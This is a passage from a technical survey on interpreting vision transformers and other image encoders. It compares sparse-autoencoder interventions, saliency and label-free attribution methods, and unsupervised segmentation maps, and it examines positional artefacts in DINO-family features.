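To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers can change the feature inside the network and observe the output. Most recent studies of this kind find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each feature vector from a few active entries in a much longer list. Each entry $j$ has its own direction $w_j$ in latent space. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, change one entry from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so that the new vector is

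$$x' = x + (z_j' - z_j)\,w_j.$$

Everything except the chosen direction stays the same.

One of their experiments comes close to testing a segmentation map. They trained a linear segmentation head on DINOv2's patch features with human labels, and found an autoencoder entry that responded to sand. They then suppressed that entry in every patch at layer 11 and ran the last layer and the head on the result. The head now labelled the sand patches "earth, ground" or "water", while the rest of the map barely changed. This shows that the last layer and the head rely on that entry's direction to recognise sand. However, the evidence consists of selected examples, and the researchers trained the head themselves, so the experiment cannot show what DINOv2 would do with sand in another task.

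In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing the image regions associated with selected features often affected an aircraft classifier's prediction. Suppressing the features themselves had a much smaller effect and never changed the predicted class. A region can therefore matter to a network even if the feature used to find it does not, perhaps because other features encode the same information.

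Any edit can disturb a network, so these experiments need controls too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) selects sets of features that should account for a classification and replaces them with their median values. In a supervised transformer, removing the selected features lowered the class score by 99.6%, averaged over sets of different sizes. Removing random features lowered it by 78.1%, so most of the drop was not specific to the selection. Keeping only the selected features distinguished them better from random ones, preserving 94.1% of the score against 30.2%. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) adds the same amount of noise to the same number of features inside and outside its selected set, and finds much larger effects inside.

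The replacement value also matters. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) found that setting the extra register tokens in DINO models to zero disrupted attention across layers, while replacing them with their average preserved it. The later layers may never have received zeros in training, so the damage can come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

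*From Edges to Depth* (2026) used a linear probe, trained to estimate the distance of objects from the camera, to find a direction in the latent space of a vision transformer. Removing that direction raised the error of the depth estimates by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction as a control changed it by less than 1%. But if the estimates come from the same probe, some increase is guaranteed, because the edit removes the direction the probe uses. Only an effect on later layers or on the network's own output shows that the network also uses it.

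*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps the image regions that contribute to a task or to a shortcut, a misleading cue that happens to predict the label, and uses these maps to decide where to intervene. Weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions changed the predictions, and the intervention worked best on the value vectors in the attention layers. However, the maps do not divide the whole image into clusters.

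None of these studies removes or edits the clusters of an unsupervised segmentation map, nor do Boubekki and colleagues or Yu and colleagues. The experiment seems feasible. One could take all patches in the "water" cluster, shift their vectors by the difference between the water centroid and the average of all centroids, and run the remaining layers. The control would shift the same number of patches from other clusters by the same distance in a random direction. In a transformer that classifies from its class token, the edit has to come before the last block, because changing the patch tokens after that block would not affect the label.

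## Comparing segmentation maps with saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel's importance to one number that a network computed, usually a class score. An encoder without a classification head has no class score, so making a saliency map for it requires choosing another number to explain.

### Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Let $s(x)$ be a network's score for one class, such as "bird", on an image $x$. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of this score with respect to each pixel value:

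$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A high value means that a small change to pixel $i$ would change the score a lot, not that the pixel produced the score. If the network already classifies the image as a bird with very high confidence, small changes to the bird may barely affect the score, and its pixels get low values.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, and fading in the photograph. It averages the derivatives along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

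$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

These values add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, so each one is a pixel's share of the rise in the score. But the shares depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so it gets no importance even if it is part of a crow.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a deep layer instead of the pixels. If $A_c(h,w)$ is the value of channel $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$, the method computes a weight for each channel and then a weighted sum at each location:

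$$w_c = \sum_{h,w}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_c(h,w)}, \qquad G(h,w) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\,A_c(h,w)\Big).$$

Versions differ by constant factors, which don't affect the relative values. The map has the resolution of the chosen layer. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2021) notes that Grad-CAM works only on very deep layers, which makes its maps coarse.

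They also found that the maps from many saliency methods barely change with the class being explained. When a classifier was given a picture of two objects, Grad-CAM marked different regions for the two classes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer, produced similar maps for both.

A larger test showed the same pattern. Gur and colleagues removed pixels from ImageNet photographs, least important first, and measured how much of its accuracy the classifier kept. Explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one raised Grad-CAM's score from 37.8 to 39.4. LRP stayed at 26.8, and integrated gradients rose only from 10.4 to 10.5.

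### Finding a number to explain

An encoder's output for a whole image, its embedding, might have 768 entries. One could draw a saliency map for each entry, but that would produce 768 maps, with no good reason to pick any one. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) points out that, unlike a classifier's outputs, the axes of a latent space don't correspond to quantities the user knows.

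An early workaround used a classifier from the encoder's own training. Some self-supervised methods create groups of images and train the encoder to sort images into them, which gives a score for each group. Gur and colleagues took these scores for an image, subtracted the scores of the most similar other image to emphasise what is unique to the first, and explained the predicted group. With their own saliency method, the subtraction raised the pixel-removal result from 37.0 to 38.1 for an encoder trained with SCAN and from 36.9 to 37.8 for one trained with SeLa. The workaround doesn't apply to an encoder such as MAE, which learns by reconstructing missing patches and so has no groups to explain.

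Crabbé and van der Schaar use the embedding itself. If $f$ is the encoder and $x$ the image, they define

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x),\, f(\tilde{x})\rangle,$$

where $f(x)$ stays fixed while $\tilde{x}$ varies. This is a single number, so ordinary saliency methods can explain it.

The idea comes from classifiers. One way to explain all of a classifier's outputs at once is to make a saliency map for each class and add the maps, weighting each by the probability of its class. Many saliency methods are linear, meaning that their map for a sum of scores is the sum of the separate maps, so running such a method once on the weighted sum of scores gives the same result. The label-free score uses the entries of the embedding as weights instead of the probabilities, so entries near zero have little influence.

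If the saliency method's values add up to the score it explains, apart from a constant, then the label-free values $b_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i = \lVert f(x)\rVert^2 - b_0,$$

where $b_0$ depends on the baseline. Each pixel then gets a share of the embedding's squared length.

The choice of saliency method matters more here than it may seem. The gradient of $g_x$ at the image itself is

$$\nabla g_x(\tilde{x})\big|_{\tilde{x}=x} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \lVert f(x)\rVert^2,$$

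so gradient saliency shows which pixels would lengthen or shorten the embedding. A change that only turned it in a new direction would count for nothing, although direction is what cosine similarity measures. If the encoder scales every embedding to length 1, the gradient is zero everywhere and the map is blank. Integrated gradients can still work in that case, because it also uses derivatives at images other than $x$.

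### Random masks and trained masks

Another approach is to hide parts of the image and see how far the embedding moves. RELAX, a method from 2023, does this with many random masks. If mask $m_n$ has values between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), and $\odot$ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel, a score of this kind can be written as

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_n m_n(i)\,\cos\big(f(x),\, f(m_n\odot x)\big)}{\sum_n m_n(i)}.$$

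A pixel gets a high score if the embedding tends to stay close to the original when that pixel is visible. The method needs no gradients, but it must run the encoder once per mask.

Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NEM-U*, train a network to predict a good mask directly. Their masking network is a decoder attached to the frozen encoder, with about 9 to 10 million trainable parameters. For each image it produces a mask $m$, and training minimises

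$$L = \sum_x \big(\lambda_1 - N\big)P + \lambda_2\lVert m\rVert_1,$$

with

$$P = -\cos\big(f(x), f(m\odot x)\big), \qquad N = -\cos\big(f(m\odot x), f((1-m)\odot x)\big).$$

The term $P$ rewards a mask that preserves the embedding, and the last term of $L$ penalises the amount of image kept. Møller and colleagues added $N$ to push the mask values towards 0 or 1. They reason that a half-hidden object would influence the embeddings of both the kept and the discarded parts, so they want to penalise masks that make these two embeddings close.

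The printed formula rewards closeness between the kept and discarded parts, although the text describes a penalty. The first term of the loss is $-(\lambda_1 + d)\,c$, where $c$ is the cosine between the full and kept images and $d$ is the cosine between the kept and discarded parts. When $c$ is positive, a larger $d$ lowers the loss. The discrepancy may only be a misprint.

For the tests, the researchers trained masking networks on 10,000 COCO photographs or 2,501 from PASCAL VOC and evaluated them on 1,000 other photographs from the same collection. They explained three ResNet-50 encoders (one supervised, two self-supervised) and a vision transformer trained with DINO. One measure, relevance mass, is the share of a map's total importance that lies inside boxes drawn by people around the objects. The other, relevance rank, takes as many of the top-ranked pixels as the boxes contain and counts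 how many of them lie inside. These are the results for DINO on VOC, with the average time per image over all the encoders:

| Method | Relevance rank | Relevance mass | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 0.761 | 0.642 | 2.048 |
| NEM-U | 0.738 | 0.749 | 0.002 |
| Integrated gradients, label-free | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.072 |
| Gradient saliency, label-free | 0.565 | 0.547 | 0.007 |

NEM-U had the highest relevance mass for every encoder on both collections, while RELAX always had the highest relevance rank. Once its masking network is trained, NEM-U is also about a thousand times faster than RELAX. But relevance mass and relevance rank both compare a map with boxes drawn by people, so a correct map would score poorly if the encoder relied on the grass around a cow.

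The paper's appendix contains a more direct test, which compares the embedding of the full image with the embeddings of the kept and discarded parts. On VOC, the results were:

| Encoder | Average mask value | Cosine, kept part | Cosine, discarded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO transformer | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
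| SwAV ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

For DINO, the mask seems to select the part of the image that matters to the embedding. The discarded part is larger, but its embedding is no closer to the original than the embedding of an image with half its pixels removed at random (0.69). For SimCLR and SwAV, both parts have embeddings close to the original, and the discarded part's is closer, so calling only the kept part important would be misleading.

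The masks also depend on how the masking network was trained. Møller and colleagues found that networks trained on COCO and VOC produced different masks for the same encoder. They chose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by looking at the masks and describe the method as robust to these settings. Yet for DINO on COCO, with $\lambda_1 = 1$, changing $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 1 raised the relevance mass from 0.439 to 0.833.

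### A worked example with four patches

Suppose an image has four patches. Two show a bird and have the vector (3, 0), and two show sky and have the vector (0, 1). The encoder averages the four vectors, so the embedding is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[2\,(3,0) + 2\,(0,1)\big] = (1.5,\ 0.5),$$

and its squared length is $1.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 2.5$.

K-means with two clusters separates the bird from the sky. With a baseline whose patch vectors are all zero, each patch contributes a quarter of the inner product between its vector and $h$ to the label-free score. That is $\frac{1}{4}(3 \times 1.5) = 1.125$ for a bird patch and $\frac{1}{4}(1 \times 0.5) = 0.125$ for a sky patch. Suppose a classifier's "bird" score is the first entry of $h$.

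| | Bird | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Area in the segmentation map | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the embedding's squared length | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the "bird" score | 100% | 0% |

All three rows are correct. The first shows that the encoder computed different features for the bird and the sky, the second that the bird's features dominate the embedding, and the third that this classifier does not use the sky's features. A researcher who saw only the saliency map of the class score might wrongly conclude that the encoder had learned nothing about sky.

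Even for the class score, the saliency methods give different results. Grad-CAM assigns values only to the bird patches, but gradient saliency at the level of the patch vectors assigns equal importance to bird and sky, because the derivative of the score with respect to a patch's first entry is 1/4 for all four patches.

Masking gives yet another result. With only the bird visible, the embedding is (1.5, 0), and its cosine with the original is 0.95. With only the sky visible, the cosine is 0.32. With only one bird patch visible, the cosine is still 0.95, because the embedding is shorter but has the same direction. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient mask would therefore keep one bird patch and discard the other, although the two have identical features and the segmentation map puts them in the same cluster.

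The embedding's attribution can also change while the differences between patches stay the same. Adding (0, 5) to every patch vector, as if the encoder added a large constant regardless of image content, makes the bird patches (3, 5), the sky patches (0, 6), and the embedding (1.5, 5.5). The bird's share of the embedding's squared length falls from 90% to 49%, but k-means with Euclidean distance still finds the same two groups because the distances between patches haven't changed. One remedy is to subtract the average embedding of many images before computing the label-free score.

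In real encoders, attention mixes information between patches, so the share assigned to the vector at a sky patch only approximates the share that would be assigned to the sky pixels themselves.

### What each kind of map can show

| | Segmentation map | Saliency map of a class score | Attribution of an embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Which regions have similar features | Which pixels affect one score | Which pixels affect the whole image's vector |
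| Dependence on a class | None, if the clustering uses no labels | Intended, but weak in some methods | None |
| Background | Every pixel gets a cluster | Little, unless it affects the score | Little, unless it affects the embedding |
| Links between images | Yes, with shared centroids | None | None |
| Graded importance | None | Yes | Yes, though NEM-U's masks are nearly all-or-nothing |
| Resolution | The feature grid, enlarged | Pixels, or a coarse grid for Grad-CAM | Pixels |
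| Runs of the encoder per image | One | One forward and one backward, or more | From one (NEM-U) to very many (RELAX) |
| Typical failure | The number of clusters or the position in the frame creates a border | The map hardly depends on the weights or the class | The baseline, a shared offset or unfamiliar masked images distort the result |

Saliency maps don't link regions across images. If one map highlights a bird's head and another highlights a dog's ear, the maps don't show whether the encoder computed similar features at the two places. Clustering can show this because it compares the features.

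The compute requirements in the table exclude preparation. Shared centroids first need a pass through many images, and NEM-U needs a trained masking network. For a single photograph, gradient saliency is the quickest to set up. For a large collection, segmentation maps also take little compute per image, because assigning 196 patches to 27 centroids takes only 5,292 vector comparisons.

Huang and colleagues claim that SegDiscover combines the advantages of saliency maps and concept-based explanations. It locates its concepts in each image, and the concepts recur across images. But unlike a saliency map, it doesn't show how important each region is. A SegDiscover map of a bird against the sky would show two regions, but not whether the embedding depended mostly on one of them. The regions' areas don't indicate this either, since in the example above the bird and the sky have equal areas but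 contribute nine to one.

### Reading a class from each patch

Patch decoding may seem to provide both kinds of map from the patch tokens. It applies a vision transformer's classification head, which normally receives the class token, to each patch token and colours the patch by its score for a class such as "bird". Researchers commonly expect the patches on the object to score highest.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this expectation on dozens of pretrained transformers. For each image in PartImageNet++, a collection with labelled objects, they compared the average decoded score of the object patches with that of the background patches, and counted the images in which the object's average was higher. For encoders trained on images and texts, such as CLIP, they used the similarity between each patch and a sentence like "a photo of a bird".

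| Encoder | Images in which the object scores higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 classifier | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 classifier | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers and a classification head | 41.1% |
| ViT-B/16 classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% |
| DeiT-S/16 classifier | 1.4% |

In CLIP, the background almost always matches the object's name better than the object does. All 26 image-text encoders in the comparison showed this inversion. Most classifiers showed the expected pattern, but the two sizes of DeiT, a family of supervised transformers, gave opposite results. The inverted classifiers were still accurate, so the inversion is not a sign that training failed.

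The pattern can differ between kinds of object even within one encoder. In the second-to-last layer of the large DINOv2, animals scored lower than their backgrounds, while other objects showed no clear pattern. In the last layer, animals showed no clear pattern, while other objects scored higher than their backgrounds.

To find out what causes the inversion, Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images, each with a random patch as the object and noise as the background. Classifiers tended towards the expected pattern when the object varied less than the noise, and towards the inverted one when it varied more. But training the same network on the same data from different random starts sometimes produced different patterns.

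They also proved that a network's outputs need not determine the pattern. Their toy transformer has one attention layer and a setting $\alpha$ that scales what the class token receives from the patches. For every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$, some choice of the other weights makes the network compute the same optimal class scores. Object patches score higher on average when $\alpha$ is positive, and background patches do when $\alpha \le -1$. The difference disappears as $\alpha$ grows very large in either direction. Two networks can therefore compute the same class scores for every image and have opposite patch-decoding maps, so a high score on the background is not evidence that the network relies on the background.

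### Why clustering may survive the inversion

An inverted map still contains a consistent difference between object and background, so I infer that clustering can still use it, although Schaffer and colleagues did not cluster the patch tokens. Suppose the bird patches score −2 along the "bird" direction and the sky patches score +2. Swapping the signs would turn the inverted map into the expected one, but the two groups are 4 apart either way. Negating every feature vector leaves all distances and cosine similarities unchanged, so k-means, which uses only distances, would group the patches the same way.

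Even when the decoded scores show no difference, the tokens may differ along other directions, which clustering also takes into account. Conversely, a difference along the "bird" direction may be too small to affect the clusters, because that direction is one of several hundred. The scores of individual object and background patches may also overlap a lot even when the background's average is higher. Each encoder has to be tested to see whether clustering separates object from background.

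*ULTra* (Hosseini, Hosseini et al., 2024) builds segmentation maps from attributions for individual patch tokens. On COCO-Stuff, its training-free version had an mIoU of 33.2 with CLIP-B/16 and 35.6 with DINO's ViT-B/16. These results suggest that CLIP's patch tokens contain enough information to form sensible regions, even though decoding them gives inverted maps. The evidence is indirect because ULTra clusters attribution maps rather than the tokens themselves.

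The inversion is a more serious problem for naming clusters. Comparing an OpenCLIP centroid with a list of words works only if patches showing a bird lie closest to the word "bird". In the OpenCLIP encoders that Schaffer and colleagues tested, the object outscored the background in at most 13.8% of images. The sky cluster could easily be named "bird", even if the clustering had separated the bird from the sky perfectly. Checking the name against the cluster's images would reveal the mistake.

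### Building segments from attributions

ULTra begins by asking where each patch token got its information. For token $z_i$ at some layer, it needs a number to explain, just as an encoder does. Hosseini and colleagues try three: the sum of the token's entries, its squared length, and a weighted sum with learned weights. Calling the chosen number $\phi(z_i)$, they compute for each earlier layer $b$

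$$C_i^{(b)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\Big[\big(\nabla_{A_h^{(b)}}\phi(z_i)\big)^+ \odot A_h^{(b)}\Big],$$

where $A_h^{(b)}$ is the table of attention weights in head $h$, the plus sign discards negative values, and the identity matrix $I$ represents information that bypasses attention. Multiplying these tables across the layers and taking row $i$ gives a map of the input patches that influenced token $i$. The method then clusters the maps of all the tokens, adds up the maps in each cluster, and assigns every pixel to the cluster whose combined map is strongest there.

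ULTra groups two tokens together if they drew on the same parts of the image, which is different from having similar features. If a photograph has two birds at opposite ends, and each bird's tokens take information mostly from that bird, ULTra could put the two birds in separate clusters, while k-means on the tokens would probably put them in one. ULTra's clusters also don't carry over to other photographs, because its maps record places in one image.

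One test of the attribution maps is to remove parts of the image and measure how far the token moves. For CLIP-B/32 on COCO-Stuff, masking regions with high attribution moved the token by 15.21 on average, and masking an equal area with low attribution moved it by 12.62. With added noise instead of masks, the figures were 10.26 and 6.83. The maps rank regions in the right order, but masking the supposedly unimportant regions had 83% of the effect of masking the important ones.

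With DINO's ViT-B/16 on COCO-Stuff, explaining the sum of a token's entries gave an mIoU of 35.6, explaining its squared length gave 31.3, and using learned weights gave 37.7. The squared length scored lowest but is the easiest to justify, because rotating the latent space would leave the tokens' lengths and the distances between them unchanged. The same rotation would change the sum of entries, so that sum depends on axes that have no particular meaning.

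ULTra is also slow because it needs separate gradients for every token. Hosseini and colleagues report that clustering failed altogether with 8 by 8 pixel patches because there were too many tokens.

### Averaging attributions over segments

The other way to combine the two kinds of map is to make the segments first and then measure the importance of each one. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) do this for image classifiers in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*. They cluster features from several depths of the network, much as NAVE does, and then rank the segments by the average saliency within each one.

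To test whether this helps, they used saliency maps to locate birds in photographs and counted how often the predicted box overlapped the true one by a required amount. With a ResNet18 and a required overlap of 70%, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, succeeded on 9.9% of images. Averaging the maps over the network's own segments raised this to 31.0%, while averaging over SLIC superpixels, which follow colour, raised it only to 11.0%. At a required overlap of 30%, averaging over the network's segments lowered the score slightly, from 97.4% to 94.4%.

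Boubekki and colleagues describe the improvement at 70% as consistent across saliency methods and networks. However, the score fell from 44.9% to 36.7% in one of their 15 comparisons, which used LRP on a VGG16, a convolutional network. The overall pattern still suggests that segments from the network's features fit objects better than colour segments do, which agrees with NAVE's localisation tests.

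A standard test of saliency maps did not show this advantage. The test removes the least important regions first and measures how long the classifier keeps its class score. Averaging LRP maps over SLIC superpixels raised the result from 25.1 to 69.3, while averaging them over the network's segments raised it only to 61.3. The researchers also searched for the removal order that scored best. In one photograph of a bird, that order removed the bird first, because the classifier still recognised a bird from the shape of the hole. They therefore doubt that the test is a good measure of importance.

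Shared segments also make it possible to compare saliency methods. The researchers clustered features from all the bird training images in STL-10 and found one cluster that contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, but also a watermark. They then measured how much importance each saliency method gave this cluster in correctly classified images. LRP gave it more importance than the other clusters (an average of 0.328 against 0.182), while Grad-CAM++ gave it less (0.367 against 0.428). Both methods were applied to the same classifier, so if they are meant to measure the same kind of importance, at most one of these rankings can be right.

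Averaging saliency over a segment can also hide a small region that matters. If a classifier recognises a bird by its beak, and the beak makes up 2% of the bird's segment, the average spreads the beak's importance over the whole bird. The bird's segment could then rank below a patch of background with moderate saliency throughout. Reporting the highest value in each segment alongside the average would help reveal such cases.

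For an encoder without a classifier, the same approach could use the label-free score. If $b_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, the total for segment $k$ is

$$B_k = \sum_{i \in \text{segment } k} b_i,$$

and the totals add up to the embedding's squared length, minus the constant $b_0$. In the four-patch example, this gives 2.25 for the bird and 0.25 for the sky. Such a map would show which regions the encoder treats as alike and how much each region contributes to the embedding. It would also inherit the weaknesses of both methods, including the choice of $K$ and the sensitivity to a shared offset.

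*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) uses a different method to make maps that are linked across images and have graded values. It trains one sparse autoencoder, with 8,192 entries, on several encoders at once, including DINO and CLIP, and forces all the encoders to use the same entries for the same input. Each entry can then produce a heat map in any image, for example of buses or cats. Unlike clusters, the heat maps can overlap, so a patch may belong to several concepts.

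The values in these heat maps show how strongly a concept is present, not how much it affects an output. The shared entries come from training that pushes the encoders toward agreement. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report a concept alignment of 0.80, where 1 means complete overlap, compared with 0.22 for an earlier method without this constraint. Because the training produces part of that alignment, the 0.80 is weak evidence that DINO and CLIP had learned the same concepts on their own.

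### Do the maps help people?

Studies with people are needed to test the impression that segmentation maps are easier to read than speckled saliency maps. Boubekki and colleagues write that averaging over segments makes saliency maps easier to interpret, and they support this with selected examples. Møller and colleagues use the sparseness of a map as a stand-in for how easily a person can understand it. Hosseini and colleagues rely on human labels and perturbations. None of the three studies tested whether the maps helped readers understand the encoder better.

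A useful experiment would ask participants to predict something about the encoder that they can't see in the photograph. One group could see segmentation maps, another saliency maps and a third only the photographs. All three would judge which of two new regions has features closer to those of a marked region, and which region would change the embedding most if it were removed. Both tasks are needed because segmentation maps would have an advantage in the first and saliency maps in the second. Some maps should come from untrained encoders, to check whether participants notice that these maps don't reflect anything the encoder learned.

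## How the maps fail on complex scenes

A photograph of one bird against the sky is easy to segment. A street or a kitchen contains dozens of objects, many of them small, half hidden or touching, and large stretches of road or wall where one patch looks much like the next. Maps of such scenes often have strips and specks that match nothing in the photograph, and some objects are missing.

How much such an error matters to an explanation depends on whether it comes from the encoder or from the clustering. A map that gives the whole top edge of the frame one colour is a poor segmentation, but it represents the encoder accurately if the encoder computes similar features for everything there. If the encoder separates cars from buildings and k-means merges them, the map is a poor segmentation and also misrepresents the encoder.

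### Clusters that follow the frame

Yu and colleagues found a positional effect in the tokens of DINOv3-Large. In its maps of COCO-Stuff photographs, the upper and lower parts of the frame fell into clusters named "ceiling" and "floor", whatever the photographs showed there. Some areas along the left and right edges also shared a cluster, named "solid". DINOv3-Base had a milder form of the problem, only along the bottom edge.

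Other encoders have similar faults. DINOv2-Large also produced clusters tied to fixed regions of the image, though a version trained with registers mostly did not. Both sizes of iBOT repeatedly produced a vehicle-like segment in the lower middle of the image.

The class names make the error look stranger than it is. K-means grouped tokens from the top of the frame, and one-to-one matching, which had to give the group some label, assigned it "ceiling" because ceilings tend to be there. The grouping itself is accurate, since these tokens do lie close together in latent space. The fault is in the encoder, at least for anyone who wants its features to depend on content alone.

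One can test a suspicious strip by cropping off the top fifth of the photograph and mapping the rest with the same centroids. If the strip reappears along the new top edge, over content that had a different colour before, it depends on position in the frame. Cropping also removes some context, so the test needs several photographs.

### Measuring the positional effect

For a whole dataset, Yu and colleagues measure how much a pixel's position $P$ reveals about its cluster $C$. The mutual information of the two is

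$$I(P;C) = \sum_{p,c} q_{pc}\,\log\frac{q_{pc}}{q_p\,q_c},$$

where $q_{pc}$ is the share of all pixels that lie at position $p$ and belong to cluster $c$, $q_p$ is the share at position $p$, and $q_c$ is the share in cluster $c$. Dividing by the entropy of the clusters gives the normalised mutual information, or NMI:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(P;C)}{H(C)}, \qquad H(C) = -\sum_c q_c\log q_c.$$

Suppose the frame has only two positions, top and bottom, and the map has two clusters, A and B, each covering half of all pixels.

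| Top pixels in A | Bottom pixels in A | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, the position determines the cluster, and in the last it reveals nothing. For the middle row, the four combinations of position and cluster have shares of 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375, where independence would give 0.25 each. With logarithms to base 2, $H(C) = 1$ and

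$$I(P;C) = 0.75\log_2\frac{0.375}{0.25} + 0.25\log_2\frac{0.125}{0.25} \approx 0.439 - 0.25 = 0.189.$$

So an NMI of only 0.19 can mean that a cluster is three times as common at the top as at the bottom.

The measure must be computed over many images, because in a single map every position has exactly one cluster and the NMI is 1 regardless of what the photograph shows. It also needs a baseline, because position and content are related. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, for example, and people are often near the centre. Yu and colleagues therefore compute the same measure for the human labels. An encoder's clusters depend too much on position only if their NMI exceeds the labels' NMI, as it did for the keys of all the encoders in their main comparison. The separate terms for each cluster show which clusters the excess comes from. For DINOv3-Large, "floor", "ceiling" and "solid"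 had unusually high values.

Across all the encoders, layers and vector types in the benchmark, higher NMI went with lower mIoU (correlation −0.59). Part of this correlation is built in, because a map identical to the labels would have exactly the labels' NMI, so any NMI above that implies mistakes. Many of the data points are also not independent, because they come from layers of the same encoder.

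Yu and colleagues hypothesize that position contributes to DINOv3-Large's lower mIoU compared with the Base version. They point out that not all segmentation errors come from position, and that the larger encoder's clusters may fit the human labels less well for other reasons, such as grouping by body part. Removing position from the features of both sizes and clustering them again would help to separate these causes.

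### Where the position comes from

The result for DINOv3 is surprising because this encoder uses rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of adding a position vector to each patch. RoPE rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's location, so the product of a query and a key depends on the offset between the two patches, not on where the pair lies in the frame.

*What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network can recover absolute position when it uses RoPE. A single attention layer was given a fixed grid of random numbers and trained to output each cell's horizontal and vertical coordinates. The layer succeeded with RoPE and with ordinary position vectors. It failed with no position encoding and with ALiBi, which lowers the attention between two patches in proportion to their distance. The paper suggests that RoPE's slowest rotations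 may carry the information about absolute position.

They also tested trained encoders for position information, using 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere and have no natural top or bottom. For each image, they fitted a linear probe to about 2.5% of the patches and used it to predict the coordinates of the rest. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position.

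| Encoder | Position encoding | $R^2$, microscope images | $R^2$, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small+ | RoPE | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 Small | Learned vectors | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MAE Base | Learned vectors | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DINO Base | Learned vectors | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| CLIP Base | Learned vectors | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| EVA02 Base | RoPE | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Supervised transformer, Base | Learned vectors | 0.07 | −0.05 |

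The noise images show that the probes didn't only pick up uneven lighting. EVA02 uses RoPE but has a very low score, so RoPE doesn't always produce the effect. The encoders trained without labels or captions have the highest scores, but Pawlowsky and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why.

Another guess, from *INSID3*, is that Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches stable during DINOv3's training, may make those similarities depend more on position as a side effect. Nobody has tested this by training the same encoder without Gram anchoring and measuring the difference.

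The probe's high score for DINO is compatible with the maps of Yu and colleagues, who found little positional effect in DINO's deeper layers, because a trained probe can rely on a few channels. Pawlowsky and colleagues found channels in DINOv2 that form almost pure ramps across the frame in every image they show. A few such channels among hundreds may hardly affect the distances in k-means. A high probe score therefore shows only that position is present in the features, and the NMI measures how far it determines the map.

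The effect also depends on the depth of the layer. Yu and colleagues saw it only in layers 2 and 3 for DINO's keys. It appeared around layer 5 in MAE's keys and was strong in every layer of DINOv3's keys. In DINOv3's tokens, it appeared abruptly in the last layers.

*AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes an automated electron microscope, reports the same trend for DINOv3 using a check that needs neither clustering nor labels. It computes the cosine similarity between a patch at the edge and every other patch, then averages the results over 45 microscope images. Patches near the edge resembled the edge patch, most strongly in the later layers. Without positional effects, the average similarity would be nearly uniform across the image.

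### Removing position from the features

Position does the most damage where there is little content. Suppose each vector has one entry for wall, one for cat and one for vertical position. A wall patch is (0.5, 0, 1) at the top of the frame and (0.5, 0, −1) at the bottom, and a cat patch is (0, 3, 1) or (0, 3, −1). The positional entries are equally large for both kinds of content, but they affect the similarities very differently:

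| Pair of patches | Cosine | Cosine without the position entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cat at the top, cat at the bottom | 0.80 | 1 |
| Wall at the top, wall at the bottom | −0.60 | 1 |
| Wall at the top, cat at the top | 0.28 | 0 |

The cats are still grouped together, but the upper wall's features are closer to the upper cat's than to the lower wall's. This fits *INSID3*, which found that DINOv3's false matches between photographs typically fell on areas such as uniform background.

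Real encoders don't keep position in one known entry, so the INSID3 researchers estimate it from an image of random noise. The noise has no content that varies systematically across the frame. They pass it through the encoder, arrange the patch vectors as the rows of a matrix, and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the matrix. If the columns of $B$ are the first few of these directions, the corrected features are

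$$\tilde{F} = F\,(I - BB^\top).$$

The correction leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and requires computing $B$ only once. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses the same correction to segment images from marked examples, and scales every vector to length 1 before and after applying it.

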